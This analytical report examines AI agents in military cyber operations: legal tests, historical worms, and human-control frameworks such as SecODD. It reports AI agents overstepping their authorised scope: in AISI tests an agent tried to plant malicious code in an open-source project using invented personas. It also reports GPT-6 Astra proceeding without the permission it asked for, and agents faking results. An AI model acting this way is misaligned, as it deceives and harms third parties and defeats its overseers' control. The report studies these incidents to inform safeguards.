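AISI's incident began on 25 July, less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one by running seven models on them, 122 runs in all. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they didn't break out. On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour.

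AISI then went through the transcripts and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

These fractions don't give a reliable rate, because most of the actions belonged to one long sequence of activity, and an agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Ten runs that influence one another give less information than ten independent runs. This problem is separate from how many runs a safety claim needs.

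In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, and publicly defended it when someone identified it as malicious. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it ran it, but in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

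The case is hard to attribute to one cause. Willison (2026), a software developer who summarised AISI's technical paper on his weblog, reproduces a diagram according to which the agent "appeared to mistakenly believe" that the project was connected with its task. The attack therefore began as a factual mistake. The missing instructions about the internet also left room for a misreading. But the agent planned to delay a fake endorsement so that it would look independent, which goes well beyond honest confusion about its target. In a military operation, checking the target's identity might have stopped the attack at the start. Once the agent was inventing people, only an outside barrier or an alert supervisor would have stopped it.

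AISI found that errors in its own prompts contributed by leading the agent, in some runs, to believe that no solution existed within the rules. In other runs, agents left their scope even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI can't say to what extent the agents thought they were in a fictional exercise, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. It is now adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" for agents with open internet access and their filters off. That is a fair criticism of the set-up, but it doesn't explain why the other five models stayed within bounds under the same conditions.

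OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported recent incidents of their own by then. AISI concludes from these incidents and its own that harm can come from agents exceeding their authorised scope in internal research, as well as from people misusing public models.

METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is too many to be a freak event at one company. But we can't calculate a failure rate from the count, because nobody has counted the runs in which agents behaved, and it includes failures, such as faked results, that are different from attacking the wrong computer.

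### Simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra

A safer way to study the problem is to simulate the people outside the scope as well as the network inside it. Independent evaluators did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a summary of OpenAI's documentation by the security company Socket. In the simulation, Astra created fake identities, as Mythos 5 had done on the live internet in July, and attempted supply-chain attacks against open-source maintainers. Such attacks reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on.

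Anyone who uses such tests to compare models has to separate a model's willingness to attack out-of-scope systems from its skill at doing so. If testers count only completed attacks, a weaker model that tried just as often and failed will look better behaved. The distinction hardly matters to the owner of an out-of-scope system, but it matters for a standard because, if the gap between two models is mostly one of skill, each more capable model will need stronger barriers even if it is no more willing to break the rules.

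Socket reports that Astra sometimes asked for permission and carried on without getting it. This suggests that Astra was aware of its limits rather than confused about them, since an agent that asks has recognised that it may be at the edge of its authority. Asking achieves nothing if the agent can proceed without an answer, so a standard could require its tools to stay locked for that action until an officer approves it.

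OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a more favourable result for realistic browsing and office work, where Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful steps such as deleting data or getting round controls. Both findings can be true, because a model may have learned to respect limits in office work and still treat a hacking exercise as a contest without limits. An armed force should therefore test whether an agent keeps to its scope in the kind of operation it is meant for, rather than rely on its good conduct elsewhere.

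### How far the evidence applies to military agents

None of these tests involved a military agent, orders from a military commander or legal advice. The agents were looking for hidden text in an exercise. Task Force Lexington builds smaller agents for single roles. These may lack the skill to do what Mythos 5 did, or may have learned different habits. Training could also make such behaviour more likely if it rewards finished missions and nobody checks how the agent finished them.

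For these tests, AISI and OpenAI switched off filters meant to block hacking. A cyber command would want those filters off too, so in that respect the tests resemble military use more closely than civilian use. The most common objection to applying the results, that the safeguards were missing, is therefore only partly right.

Other safeguards, such as standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions before they run, would still be useful to an armed force. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and harness it uses for its products, and the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it has an obvious interest in the result. Even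 a reduction of that size could leave some agents attacking when many are running. In July, it would have cut the number of attackers from 700 to seven, and a single agent can start a break-in.

Agents may also behave differently when they think a network is simulated. If they exceed their authorised scope more often in exercises, tests will overstate the danger on a live network. But armed forces train their agents on cyber ranges, and an agent that has learned there to treat every machine as a permitted target might do the same on a real network, or mistake a real network for another exercise.

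Figures from actual operations would answer some of these questions, but only armed forces could collect them. Just Security proposes that when a private company's AI operation under the new American programme exceeds its scope, the office running the programme should report the incident to several committees of Congress. It also proposes making as much as possible public. The armed services could have the same duty for their own agents, keeping the details secret but reporting the number of incidents alongside the number of operations.

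## Foreseeable and limited effects

An agent can attack the correct server and still harm other people or systems. Such harm is called a collateral effect. For example, the server may also run programs for a hospital, or the agent's code may spread to other machines. Planners need to be able to estimate collateral effects beforehand, and the agent's design has to limit them in case the estimate is wrong.

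### The legal tests as engineering requirements

An attack must pass three tests under the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets and not to use weapons whose effects they can't direct or limit. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions require attackers, where feasible, to check the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains all three tests. The United States hasn't joined the treaty but accepts the basic tests.

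To comply with the principle of distinction, engineers can use the target check that blocks a harmful command on any machine the order doesn't cover. The check has to treat an unclear match as a failure, and code that copies itself has to repeat the check on every new machine.

Proportionality requires someone to forecast the harm by listing who depends on the target, estimating what an outage would do to them and stating how uncertain the estimate is. Software can help with the list, but it can't calculate whether the harm is "excessive", because the law contains no formula for weighing injured patients against delayed tanks. Engineers can keep the operation close to the forecast. If a commander accepts a six-hour outage, the design has to make a six-day outage very unlikely.

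To take precautions, the staff need several options to compare and a way to cancel the operation until the last moment. They also need to know about the civilian networks around the target, but an agent told to stay out of those networks can't map them from the inside, so the staff must find out by other means who shares the target's power supply or data centre. Lawyers can examine the target check and the means of cancelling in a weapons review before an army adopts the agent, but the staff have to forecast the effects of each operation separately.

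All three tests depend on what the attacker could reasonably have expected, not on what actually happened. The Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) summarises a panel of experts who concluded that people using AI in cyber operations must consider machine error earlier and more often than before. An agent's known mistakes are therefore foreseeable. If it disabled the wrong machine in one test out of 50, the staff who launch it have to expect that it could do so again. They can't make such errors unforeseeable by testing less, because testing is one of the precautions available to them.

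### When an operation counts as an attack

Most of these rules apply only to an "attack", which the treaty defines as an act of violence against the adversary. This definition is easy to apply to a bombing but harder to apply to cyber operations, which mostly change data and leave the equipment intact.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding account of international law in cyberspace, counts an operation as an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Its experts disagreed about computers that stop working without physical damage. According to the panel summary from the Lieber Institute, most would call this damage only if restoring the computer requires replacing physical parts. On that view, ruining a server's control chip is an attack, but deleting its operating system may not be, because a technician can reinstall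 it. The US Department of Defense's manual instead tests whether the same effects, caused by physical means, would count as a use of force between states. Lawyers also disagree about whether data are an "object", which affects whether a clinic's records have the same protection as its building.

In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), Pouw and Pijpers, two officers at the Netherlands Defence Academy, give an example in which two states use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware disables military systems, and the failures spread to civilian systems, with severe consequences. One state considers this an attack and applies all the rules on targets, proportionality and precautions. The other considers it an ordinary military operation and applies only a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Pouw and Pijpers warn that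 states may design operations to stay just below the threshold for an attack, where AI can do great harm with little legal scrutiny.

A safety standard can avoid this dispute by requiring a target check, a forecast and a way to cancel for any operation likely to disable a system or destroy data, however the state classifies it legally. Armed forces may object to limits that the law doesn't impose on them. But allies could then use the same agent together without first agreeing on a definition, and the forecast could be short where little can go wrong, such as when blocking a propaganda website for an hour.

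### The rules outside armed conflict

Pouw and Pijpers assume that the vast majority of offensive cyber operations take place in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict doesn't apply. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, Haataja (2024) explains the three main rules that apply in peacetime.

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force, with exceptions such as self-defence. Many states judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force by its "scale and effects", so one that kills people or destroys property is likely to qualify. The rule against intervention prohibits a state from coercing another in matters the latter is free to decide, such as its foreign policy. The threshold for violating sovereignty is lower but disputed. France and Iran appear to consider any unauthorised entry into their networks a violation. New Zealand maintains that some intrusions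 are not violations, and Britain doesn't accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break.

Only the rule against intervention requires intent, so a state may have used force illegally if an agent it sent to copy files wrecks a foreign power station by mistake. Lawyers generally consider espionage lawful when it has little or no effect on the target, so the legality of using an agent to spy can depend on whether it crashes any systems.

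### Stuxnet, NotPetya and WannaCry

Stuxnet, NotPetya and WannaCry were programs that copied themselves from machine to machine without a human directing them. None was an AI agent, but differences in their design affected who was harmed.

Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli project, was made for one plant, at Natanz. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, note that it needed human help to get into the plant's computers. Its makers knew which hardware and software the plant used and tested the program against them. Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 centrifuges, according to Haataja, and spread by accident to computers in other countries. It did no damage there because it checked whether it had reached its target. It was programmed to shut itself off after 24 June 2012.

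Stuxnet would meet requirements to identify its target before doing damage and to expire, but not a requirement to stay inside the target network. Its expiry date was also late, about two years after researchers discovered it in 2010. The operators had servers for sending it commands, but Natanz's network had no outside connection, so they couldn't have recalled the copies inside the plant.

Some lawyers think Stuxnet would probably have satisfied the principles of distinction and proportionality in a war. But it was used in peacetime, and Haataja reports that its physical damage is generally considered a use of force. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a guide by the European think tank Interface to state conduct short of war, lists the damage to the centrifuges as an example of an irresponsible operation. Even well-designed limits on an attack's effects can't make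 up for the lack of a legal basis.

NotPetya spread from the servers of a small Ukrainian software company in June 2017. It crippled government and business computers in Ukraine and then reached companies around the world. Britain and the United States blamed Russia. The White House put the damage at "billions of dollars" in a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2018), and the more familiar figure of $10 billion is also a White House estimate. Six of the largest corporate victims, including the drug company Merck and the shipping company Maersk, reported losses totaling about $2.3 billion, so most of the $10 billion depends on estimates of other victims' losses.

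Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET's finding that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. That is hard to reconcile with the $10 billion figure if both refer to money. It would leave $2 billion in losses for the rest of the world, and the six companies, all based outside Ukraine, lost more than that. ESET may have been counting infected machines.

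NotPetya would fail almost every requirement. It disabled the machines it reached without checking whether they belonged to a Ukrainian ministry or a Danish shipping line. It was limited only in that it started among the customers of a Ukrainian firm, and this stopped containing it once it entered a multinational's network. An AI agent would have the same flaw if its operators checked only the first machine it entered.

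WannaCry also spread worldwide, in May 2017. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, and British hospitals were among its victims. Before doing any damage, it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address to track the infections and learned only afterwards that he had halted most of them. WannaCry's developers may have included the check to detect whether analysts were running the program in a test environment.

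Like NotPetya, WannaCry would fail on target checks and on spread. It had a working stop, but that shouldn't count as a pass, because there is no sign that its developers meant to use it and anyone who read the code could trigger it. The stop also did nothing for files already encrypted, or for machines that couldn't reach the web address it relied on. A military agent needs a stop that its operators control and have tested, including on networks where the signal may not get through.

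### Principles for responsible operations

Infosecurity Magazine's *Responsible Cyber Operations* lists NotPetya, WannaCry and Russia's SolarWinds espionage campaign as examples of irresponsible cyber power. *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) is less critical of SolarWinds. The Russian operators installed backdoors, which give hidden access, at thousands of organisations, but disabled almost all of them without using them. Soon afterwards, Chinese operators exploiting Microsoft Exchange mail servers put backdoors on every vulnerable server they could find and protected them only with easily guessed passwords, which let criminals in too.

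Adams and colleagues want governments to judge operations by such technical choices, many of which victims can verify afterwards. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, counts six norms in their proposal and notes that states have not accepted any common framework. The norms were written for human operators and self-spreading programs, and some are much harder to apply to an agent that plans its own route.

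The proposal starts with testing tools thoroughly before use. Staff can test the tools they give an agent, but the agent may write a new program during an operation. Interface considers using AI-generated code without thorough review to be one way of losing control. One solution would be to make the agent test any new code on a copy of the target first, though the copy will never match the real network exactly.

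Operators should also select targets carefully instead of breaking into every system they can. An agent can do this if software outside it enforces the target list. It may be better than people at examining 5,000 machines to find the ten that matter.

The hardest norm for an agent to follow is that forbidden targets stay forbidden throughout the operation, even when hackers would only pass through them to reach something else. Adams and colleagues mention Russian operators who passed through medical devices when safer routes were available. A human team can choose its route in advance and have a lawyer review it, but an agent chooses as it goes and may pick a badly secured hospital scanner because it is easy to break into. The ban therefore has to cover every machine on the route, and the agent has to treat any device it can't identify as forbidden, even though this will rule out some routes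 that would have been harmless.

For automated programs, Adams and colleagues recommend firm boundaries, a built-in way for operators to stop the program at any time, and checks that prevent it from acting on forbidden targets. They add that "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm" in almost all cases. This is convincing for a program like Stuxnet, whose intelligence consisted of fixed checks that it couldn't bypass by reasoning. The argument is weaker for an agent, because a smarter agent is safer only if it can't use its intelligence to get around the checks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 wrote down their limits and exceeded them anyway.

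Keeping criminals from using the operators' backdoors mostly requires securing each one and removing it when the operation ends. An agent can protect its access as well as a person can, but it may create dozens of accounts and lose track of some. In AISI's July tests, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left online. A separate program should record each account or backdoor the agent creates, so that someone can remove them all at the end.

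The last norm concerns political authorisation, technical quality control and a log that others can review. An agent makes logging easier, since every command already passes through software. Authorisation is harder, because the agent may change a plan many times in an hour after officials approve it. Officials can still approve limits on the plan, provided they understand what those limits still allow.

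The National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) sets out three principles for Britain's offensive cyber organisation: being accountable, precise and calibrated. Lawfare explains these as complying with domestic and international law, timing and targeting operations precisely, and carefully assessing their intended impact. According to The Record, the force contrasts its work with the "reckless" NotPetya and Exchange operations.

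The people and institutions behind an agent are accountable for its actions, although its records can help them explain those actions. Precision in targets and timing is achievable because a gateway outside the agent can enforce both. Calibration is the hardest of the three because a staff normally assesses a plan's impact before carrying it out, but the agent will write much of the plan after that assessment.

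### Whether anyone can foresee an agent's effects

Haataja argues that the effects of autonomous capabilities in offensive operations are "generally known in advance", so states can design the capabilities to be lawful. He reasons that armed forces often develop such a capability for one particular operation, so they know where they will use it and what it is supposed to do, as Stuxnet's makers did.

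Other lawyers think that autonomous capabilities are unlikely to comply with the law in complex settings unless a human controls them in real time. They accept that software can recognise a distinctive target in a quiet network, and also cite Stuxnet as an example. They doubt that it can assess a crowded network in which soldiers and civilians share the same servers, or predict how the situation will develop. Some would allow an exception for a target that a commander has already confirmed, in an isolated and unchanging network where civilians cannot be harmed, provided the software is predictable and aborts in cases of doubt.

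Haataja and his critics both use Stuxnet as an example. They disagree about whether the makers of such a program know the target network and the program's behaviour before launch, not about what the program could do. Haataja assumes that in offensive operations they normally know both. His critics have in mind networks that change or that nobody has fully mapped, and programs that adapt to those networks.

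Haataja himself drops the premise when he turns to AI. He imagines an "AI Stuxnet" that is given only the goal of disrupting the centrifuge computers and works out the steps itself. He accepts that it may act in ways its developers don't understand and that it is more likely to cause unintended effects. He is also wary of software that automatically strikes back at an attacker, because it would have to make legal and political judgements that nobody can fully program. He is therefore closer to his critics on agents than his general claim suggests, but they differ over the remedy. Haataja recommends rigorous testing and limits on how long the software operates and how far it spreads, for example by making it erase itself. His critics think real-time human control is necessary in most cases.

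Haataja and the critics are also partly answering different legal questions. Haataja writes about force, intervention and sovereignty, which usually depend on an operation's effects. The critics are mainly concerned with distinction and proportionality, which require a judgement about particular civilians at a particular time. A program could do exactly what its makers predicted and still fail those tests because an ambulance service moved to the target server the day before.

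When an agent plans its own route, it helps to separate the final harmful action from the steps leading to it. The staff can fix the final action in advance, for example by giving the agent only one program that can stop a service, after testing that it stops one service for six hours. The effects of that program are about as foreseeable as Haataja claims, but the staff can't foresee the steps the agent will take before running it, and those steps can also cause harm.

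The staff can't predict the agent's route, but they can assume it will do the worst that its access and tools allow, much as fuze engineers do with software. If the resulting harm would be excessive, they remove tools or close off parts of the network until it wouldn't be. This method would rule out some operations that would have gone well. But if the barriers hold, the commander can assess the worst case before launch, without relying on an unreliable forecast of the agent's choices.

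### A proportionality judgement with an unknown program

Suppose the enemy headquarters that shares a server with a clinic is using its messaging program to coordinate a river crossing. The staff want an agent to shut the server down for six hours. While surveying the server, the agent finds a third program, which exchanges short messages with about 40 devices around the city. The agent can't identify the program.

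The analysts think there is a 70 per cent chance that the unknown program tracks stock for a warehouse and a 30 per cent chance that it dispatches ambulances. A medical adviser estimates that six hours without the clinic's records would cause 0.3 deaths or serious injuries on average, or about three in every ten such outages. Losing ambulance dispatch for the same time would add two. The expected number of civilian casualties is then

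0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 2.3 = 0.9.

Two thirds of this figure comes from the unidentified program. The average also obscures the choice the commander faces, because the expected number is either 0.3 or 2.3, depending on what the program does.

The server might also fail to restart. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it stays down for 24 hours, and harm grows in line with time, the estimate becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 1.17.

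The law doesn't provide a number to compare with 1.17. The commander has to judge whether that much harm would be excessive, given the advantage of cutting the headquarters off for six hours during the crossing, and reasonable commanders could disagree. The medical adviser's figures are also rough, so the second decimal place isn't reliable.

The calculation is more useful for choosing precautions. Watching the unknown program's traffic for another two hours might reveal what it does. If the crossing is due tomorrow, the staff have time for this and should do it before the commander decides. They should also consider stopping only the messaging program. If the crossing begins in 20 minutes, the commander may have to decide with the information at hand, including the 30 per cent chance of ambulances. The staff mustn't present the warehouse as certain when it is only probable.

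The enemy should have kept its military messages off a server that a clinic uses, if it had a practical alternative. Even if the enemy failed to do so, the attacker must still count the expected harm to the clinic's patients.

The agent must keep reporting facts that bear on the order after the attack begins. Suppose the commander approves the shutdown and an hour later the agent finds that the program does dispatch ambulances. The commander approved the shutdown on the basis of a 30 per cent chance of this, so the agent has to alert the staff at once. They can still spare the ambulance service five hours of the outage, but only if the agent can turn the server back on.

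## Human control and reversible action

A standard needs rules on human control and on reversing an agent's actions. For example, if an agent shuts down a server and then reports that the server dispatches ambulances, the report helps only if someone reads it in time and can turn the server back on. The published requirements are most detailed for defensive agents, which work on networks that their owners can inspect and repair.

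### Degrees of human control

With approval before each action, the agent proposes a step and waits for a person to accept it. With supervision, the agent acts on its own while a person watches and can override it. An override is a human decision that stops or changes an action in time to affect the outcome, so a stop command that arrives after the agent has wiped a database doesn't count. With approval of the mission only, an officer sets the goal and limits beforehand, and the agent then acts with no one watching.

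Suppose an agent finds a suspicious program on a clerk's laptop. If the agent needs approval to disconnect the laptop, an analyst looks at the evidence first. If an analyst is only supervising, the agent disconnects the laptop, and the analyst sees it go offline and can reconnect it. If an officer approved only the mission, the officer might read about the disconnection in the log the next morning.

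The AutoPractices Project's toolkit *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), written with help from 49 specialists, offers a test of whether people really have control. They must be able to understand the system and reasonably foresee its effects, decide what to do in time, and act in a way that changes how the system is used. An analyst with a stop button fails this test if she doesn't know what the server is for, or if the agent finishes before she can press the button.

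The toolkit treats human intervention as a spectrum, with more of it where the risk is higher. Some lawyers similarly argue that the degree of human control should depend on the context. An agent might block an unknown address by itself but need approval to disconnect a fuel depot. This suits cyber operations better than a single rule for each agent, because one agent may take both actions within a minute. But somebody has to decide which context applies, and an agent that does so is setting its own level of supervision. The US directive on autonomous weapons also leaves the degree of control open, because it only specifies "appropriate levels of human judgment".

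### Why approval can be empty

Suppose an agent on an army network proposes a defensive action every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour. An analyst needs about three minutes to read the evidence, find out what the affected machine does and decide, so she can review 20 an hour. Over an eight-hour shift, she would review 160 of the agent's 1,440 proposals. Her unit can assign nine analysts to the agent, let possible intrusions wait, or expect her to approve each proposal in 20 seconds. The unit is likely to choose the last option because it needs no extra staff and causes no delay.

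Lieutenant General Eubank's example of an agent that did six months of an officer's work in two days raises the same problem. Six months is about 125 working days. If checking the work takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand, the check takes about 12.5 days, and the agent could finish six more jobs of that size in the meantime.

Some actions must happen too fast for a person to approve them. ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has to build systems that respond to malicious activity within microseconds. People can only set the limits for such responses in advance.

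Even an analyst with enough time to check an agent's proposals may stop doing so. If 98 per cent of proposals are right, approving everything keeps the queue empty and is rarely a mistake. A colleague who checks each proposal falls behind and finds few errors, so she looks like the worse employee. But at 180 proposals an hour, approving everything means three or four wrong approvals an hour. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement automation bias, and it grows stronger when the agent is usually right.

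Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, argue in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that trust is lacking between operators and agents because AI decisions are opaque. They consider this one part of a "control deficit", a widening gap between what agents can do and people's means of governing them. Better explanations would help analysts, who would still need time to read them.

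The AutoPractices toolkit recommends limits on the overall speed of decision-making. For example, a unit could let its agent disconnect at most 20 machines an hour so that the analyst can keep up, but this would help an intruder who takes over 100 machines an hour. The unit could also add deliberately wrong proposals to the queue, without carrying them out, and count how many the analyst rejects, because her approval isn't a safeguard if she approves most of them.

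### False alarms

A defensive agent that mistakes ordinary activity for an intrusion can shut down its own side's service. Roger Greenwell, chief information officer of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs networks for the whole US military, said that national security missions cannot tolerate outages, according to ExecutiveGov. His counterpart at the Defense Intelligence Agency said that about 600 organisations connect to the intelligence services' shared network. He warned that without clear limits, one AI system's actions could affect every connected network.

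Even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than correct ones, because intrusions are rare. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* includes a statement by Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, that the Army's AI monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 per cent. A commander can't tell from that figure how often the platform flags harmless activity. Suppose a detector catches nine intrusions in ten and wrongly flags only one harmless event in 1,000. On a day with 100,000 events, ten of them hostile, it raises nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. If an agent disconnected a machine after every alarm, about 92 per cent of the disconnections would be mistakes.

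A defender often needs information from outside the alert to recognise a false alarm. For example, ten thousand renamed files can look like an attack, but the maintenance schedule may show that the change was planned. Most current defensive agents learn by trial and error in simulated networks. Dotterrer and colleagues report that such agents are good at fast choices, such as adjusting a firewall, but struggle with context and with unfamiliar networks. They are therefore weakest at the reasoning that would prevent many self-inflicted outages.

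### SecODD

*SecODD*, a 2026 paper by the South Korean researchers Kang, Yun and Choi, proposes a framework for deciding when a defensive agent may act on its own. It adapts the operational design domain, a concept from the rules for self-driving cars that lets a car drive itself only under specified conditions.

**The permitted set.** An operator lists the combinations of assets, times, data and responses in which the agent may act:

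permitted set ⊆ assets × times × data × responses

An action must be allowed on all four counts. In the researchers' example, an agent may isolate a test machine during normal supervised operation. It needs approval from two people to act on production systems, which do the organisation's real work, and explicit permission in advance where sensitive data are involved. If information about planned network changes is missing or out of date, the agent may only give advice.

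Another rule expands the set of actions the agent may take in some circumstances. A strong sign of ransomware, together with a recent check that the reporting system is intact, may temporarily allow the agent to isolate a production server. This is sensible because ransomware can spread while staff look for two people to approve a response. However, the rule makes the agent's decision depend much more on the warning signs, so an intruder who can fake them could get the agent to isolate the server.

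**Control states.** The agent is always in one of four states, which determine how much it may do by itself.

| State | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose an action and wait for approval | An analyst signs off a response plan |
| Reversible automated | Act alone if staff can reverse the action within a set time | Quarantining one machine for a few minutes |
| High-impact automated | Take serious actions under prior authorisation, with a compulsory review afterwards | Freezing the account that a critical program runs under |
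| Halt | Use only a minimum of low-risk functions | An operator suspends the agent after a fault |

The high-impact state resembles a system in which people approve only the mission, but Kang and colleagues also require two people to approve any high-impact action that affects users' identities, customer-facing systems or rules shared between organisations. The label "automated" is therefore misleading for many of the most serious actions.

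**The probability of an override.** Kang and colleagues define a quantity that turns human oversight into something inspectors can measure:

P = probability that a qualified person can override the agent within the time limit, given its state and the time

Operators estimate it from records of how quickly people acknowledge alerts, tests of the override channel and confirmation that someone is on call. Suppose a qualified analyst is on duty 95 per cent of the time, notices an alert soon enough in 80 per cent of cases, and has a working override channel 99 per cent of the time. If these are independent,

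P = 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.99 ≈ 0.75.

In one case out of four, nobody could stop the agent in time, even though the unit has a supervisor and a stop button. The time limit for an override matters as much as the probability that it succeeds, because an override that takes five minutes cannot prevent damage done in five seconds.

A high value of P also doesn't mean the analyst will make good decisions. If she acknowledges every alert within seconds without reading any, the records will still look excellent. Kang and colleagues insist that a dashboard counts as oversight only if a qualified person can understand an action and override it, but their main measures are the delay and whether an override is viable. Planting wrong proposals would also test understanding.

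**Rollback** means returning a system to its state before an automated action. SecODD requires a rehearsed rollback for every reversible action and a documented fallback with as little risk as possible for every high-impact action. Operators measure the time from the start of the rollback until the system is safe again. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act alone until it passes a new test.

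Rollback restores computers but not everything that depended on them. If a convoy leaves half-fuelled because the ordering system was down for ten minutes, it is still short of fuel after the system is reconnected.

**Tamper-evident logs** record the alerts the agent received, the versions of its model and rules, its confidence, the actions it considered, the commands it ran and any overrides. The agent must be unable to rewrite them. For high-impact systems, the researchers recommend a one-way channel that lets data into the store but not out. Inspectors also check a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so that a change to an old entry shows up in all the later ones. The default pass mark is 95 per cent of the required records, so a log could pass without the record that explains an accident.

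An operator that meets seven conditions, including independent tests and incident reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days, would have evidence that it took due care. Kang and colleagues do not propose giving it legal immunity.

### Two invented incidents

Kang and colleagues apply the framework to two hypothetical incidents. In one, staff are moving files in an approved migration, and a critical server is renaming files in bulk, as often happens in a ransomware attack. An agent in the reversible state detects the renaming and isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes the account that a program runs under, cutting off a service that customers use.

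The logs, the speed of the override and the rollback pass the audit. The agent's action fails because its permitted actions were set without accounting for the migration. This happened mostly because the operator hadn't linked its change schedule to the agent. The researchers propose limiting the agent to advice when such information is missing, requiring two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything, and suspending its authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of asset.

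The framework's designers run all three actions in the reversible state, although their definition gives freezing such an account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action. In the high-impact state, the agent would have faced stricter requirements, probably including approval by two people. If the designers can place an action one state too low, a unit under pressure to respond quickly will do the same. A standard should therefore list common actions and the state each belongs in, instead of leaving each unit to decide.

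The other incident involves an agent that protects passwords and has permission to revoke an entire organisation's login credentials. Maintenance leaves a server's clock wrong, and many logins fail at once because users' one-time codes depend on that clock. The agent mistakes the failures for an attack with stolen passwords and locks everyone out, and its supervisors hear about it only afterwards. The agent fails on the permitted set and on human control.

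Under one proposal, the agent could lock users out only if two named officials approved. While waiting for approval, it could slow down login attempts or ask for more proof of identity, which would cause much less trouble if the alarm were false. A lockout might also affect the administrators who have to reverse it, in which case they would need an emergency account that the agent can't revoke.

This analytic evaluation applied the researchers' rules to facts they had chosen, and they describe the resulting passes and failures as illustrative. They didn't run an agent on a network, time an analyst or count outages. The exercise shows that the rules produce definite verdicts, which many principles for military AI don't, but it provides no evidence that units following the rules would suffer fewer outages. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) has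 the same limitation. It distinguishes assisted, augmented and fully autonomous agents and links the choice to an organisation's experience in cybersecurity, but Malatji hasn't tested the scheme on live networks.

### How the US military delegates

Army Cyber Command gradually gives its AI agents more freedom. An agent needs a "Job Qualification Readiness" approval before it receives a supervised mission, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*. It works in a closed test environment before it moves to the Army's own network. Eubank's staff meet daily to set limits and decide which risks an agent may answer for. At the TechNet Augusta conference in August 2026, he said that "humans are all responsible for risk", according to DefenseScoop. Ceder reports that military personnel watch agents do routine tasks and that the command's governance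 board decides which tasks no longer need supervision.

Deciding task by task is a sound approach and close to context-based control, but how well the board applies it is harder to judge. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), Eubank said in October that none of the agents "have strayed to this point" and that the command wants to reduce the guardrails incrementally. He didn't define straying or give the board's criteria. Each retraining also makes an agent's earlier record weaker evidence of how it will behave.

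His assurance that all work has a human in the loop is also less precise than it sounds. According to MeriTalk, he described teams of agents that check in with a human team daily. People can use a daily check to find mistakes and improve training, but not to override an action that takes a minute.

The Army may relax control further in a war. After its tabletop exercise in April 2026, Pugh asked whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation, since the Army might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime. Eubank said his team probably needed to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Waiting for approval does more harm in a war, but so does a false alarm that leads an agent to isolate a fuel server when tanks need fuel. The Army could let agents do more on office laptops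 while still requiring approval for actions on systems that support current operations.

The Army's solicitation for Project Griffin, a programme for agents that respond to intrusions, turns several of these ideas into product requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*. Administrators must be able to set how confident the system has to be before it responds at a given level. A "master kill switch" must stop pending higher-level actions within seconds, and an "undo" function must reverse the agents' commands, which range from temporary firewall blocks to repairing software flaws. An automatic audit trail must cover every action.

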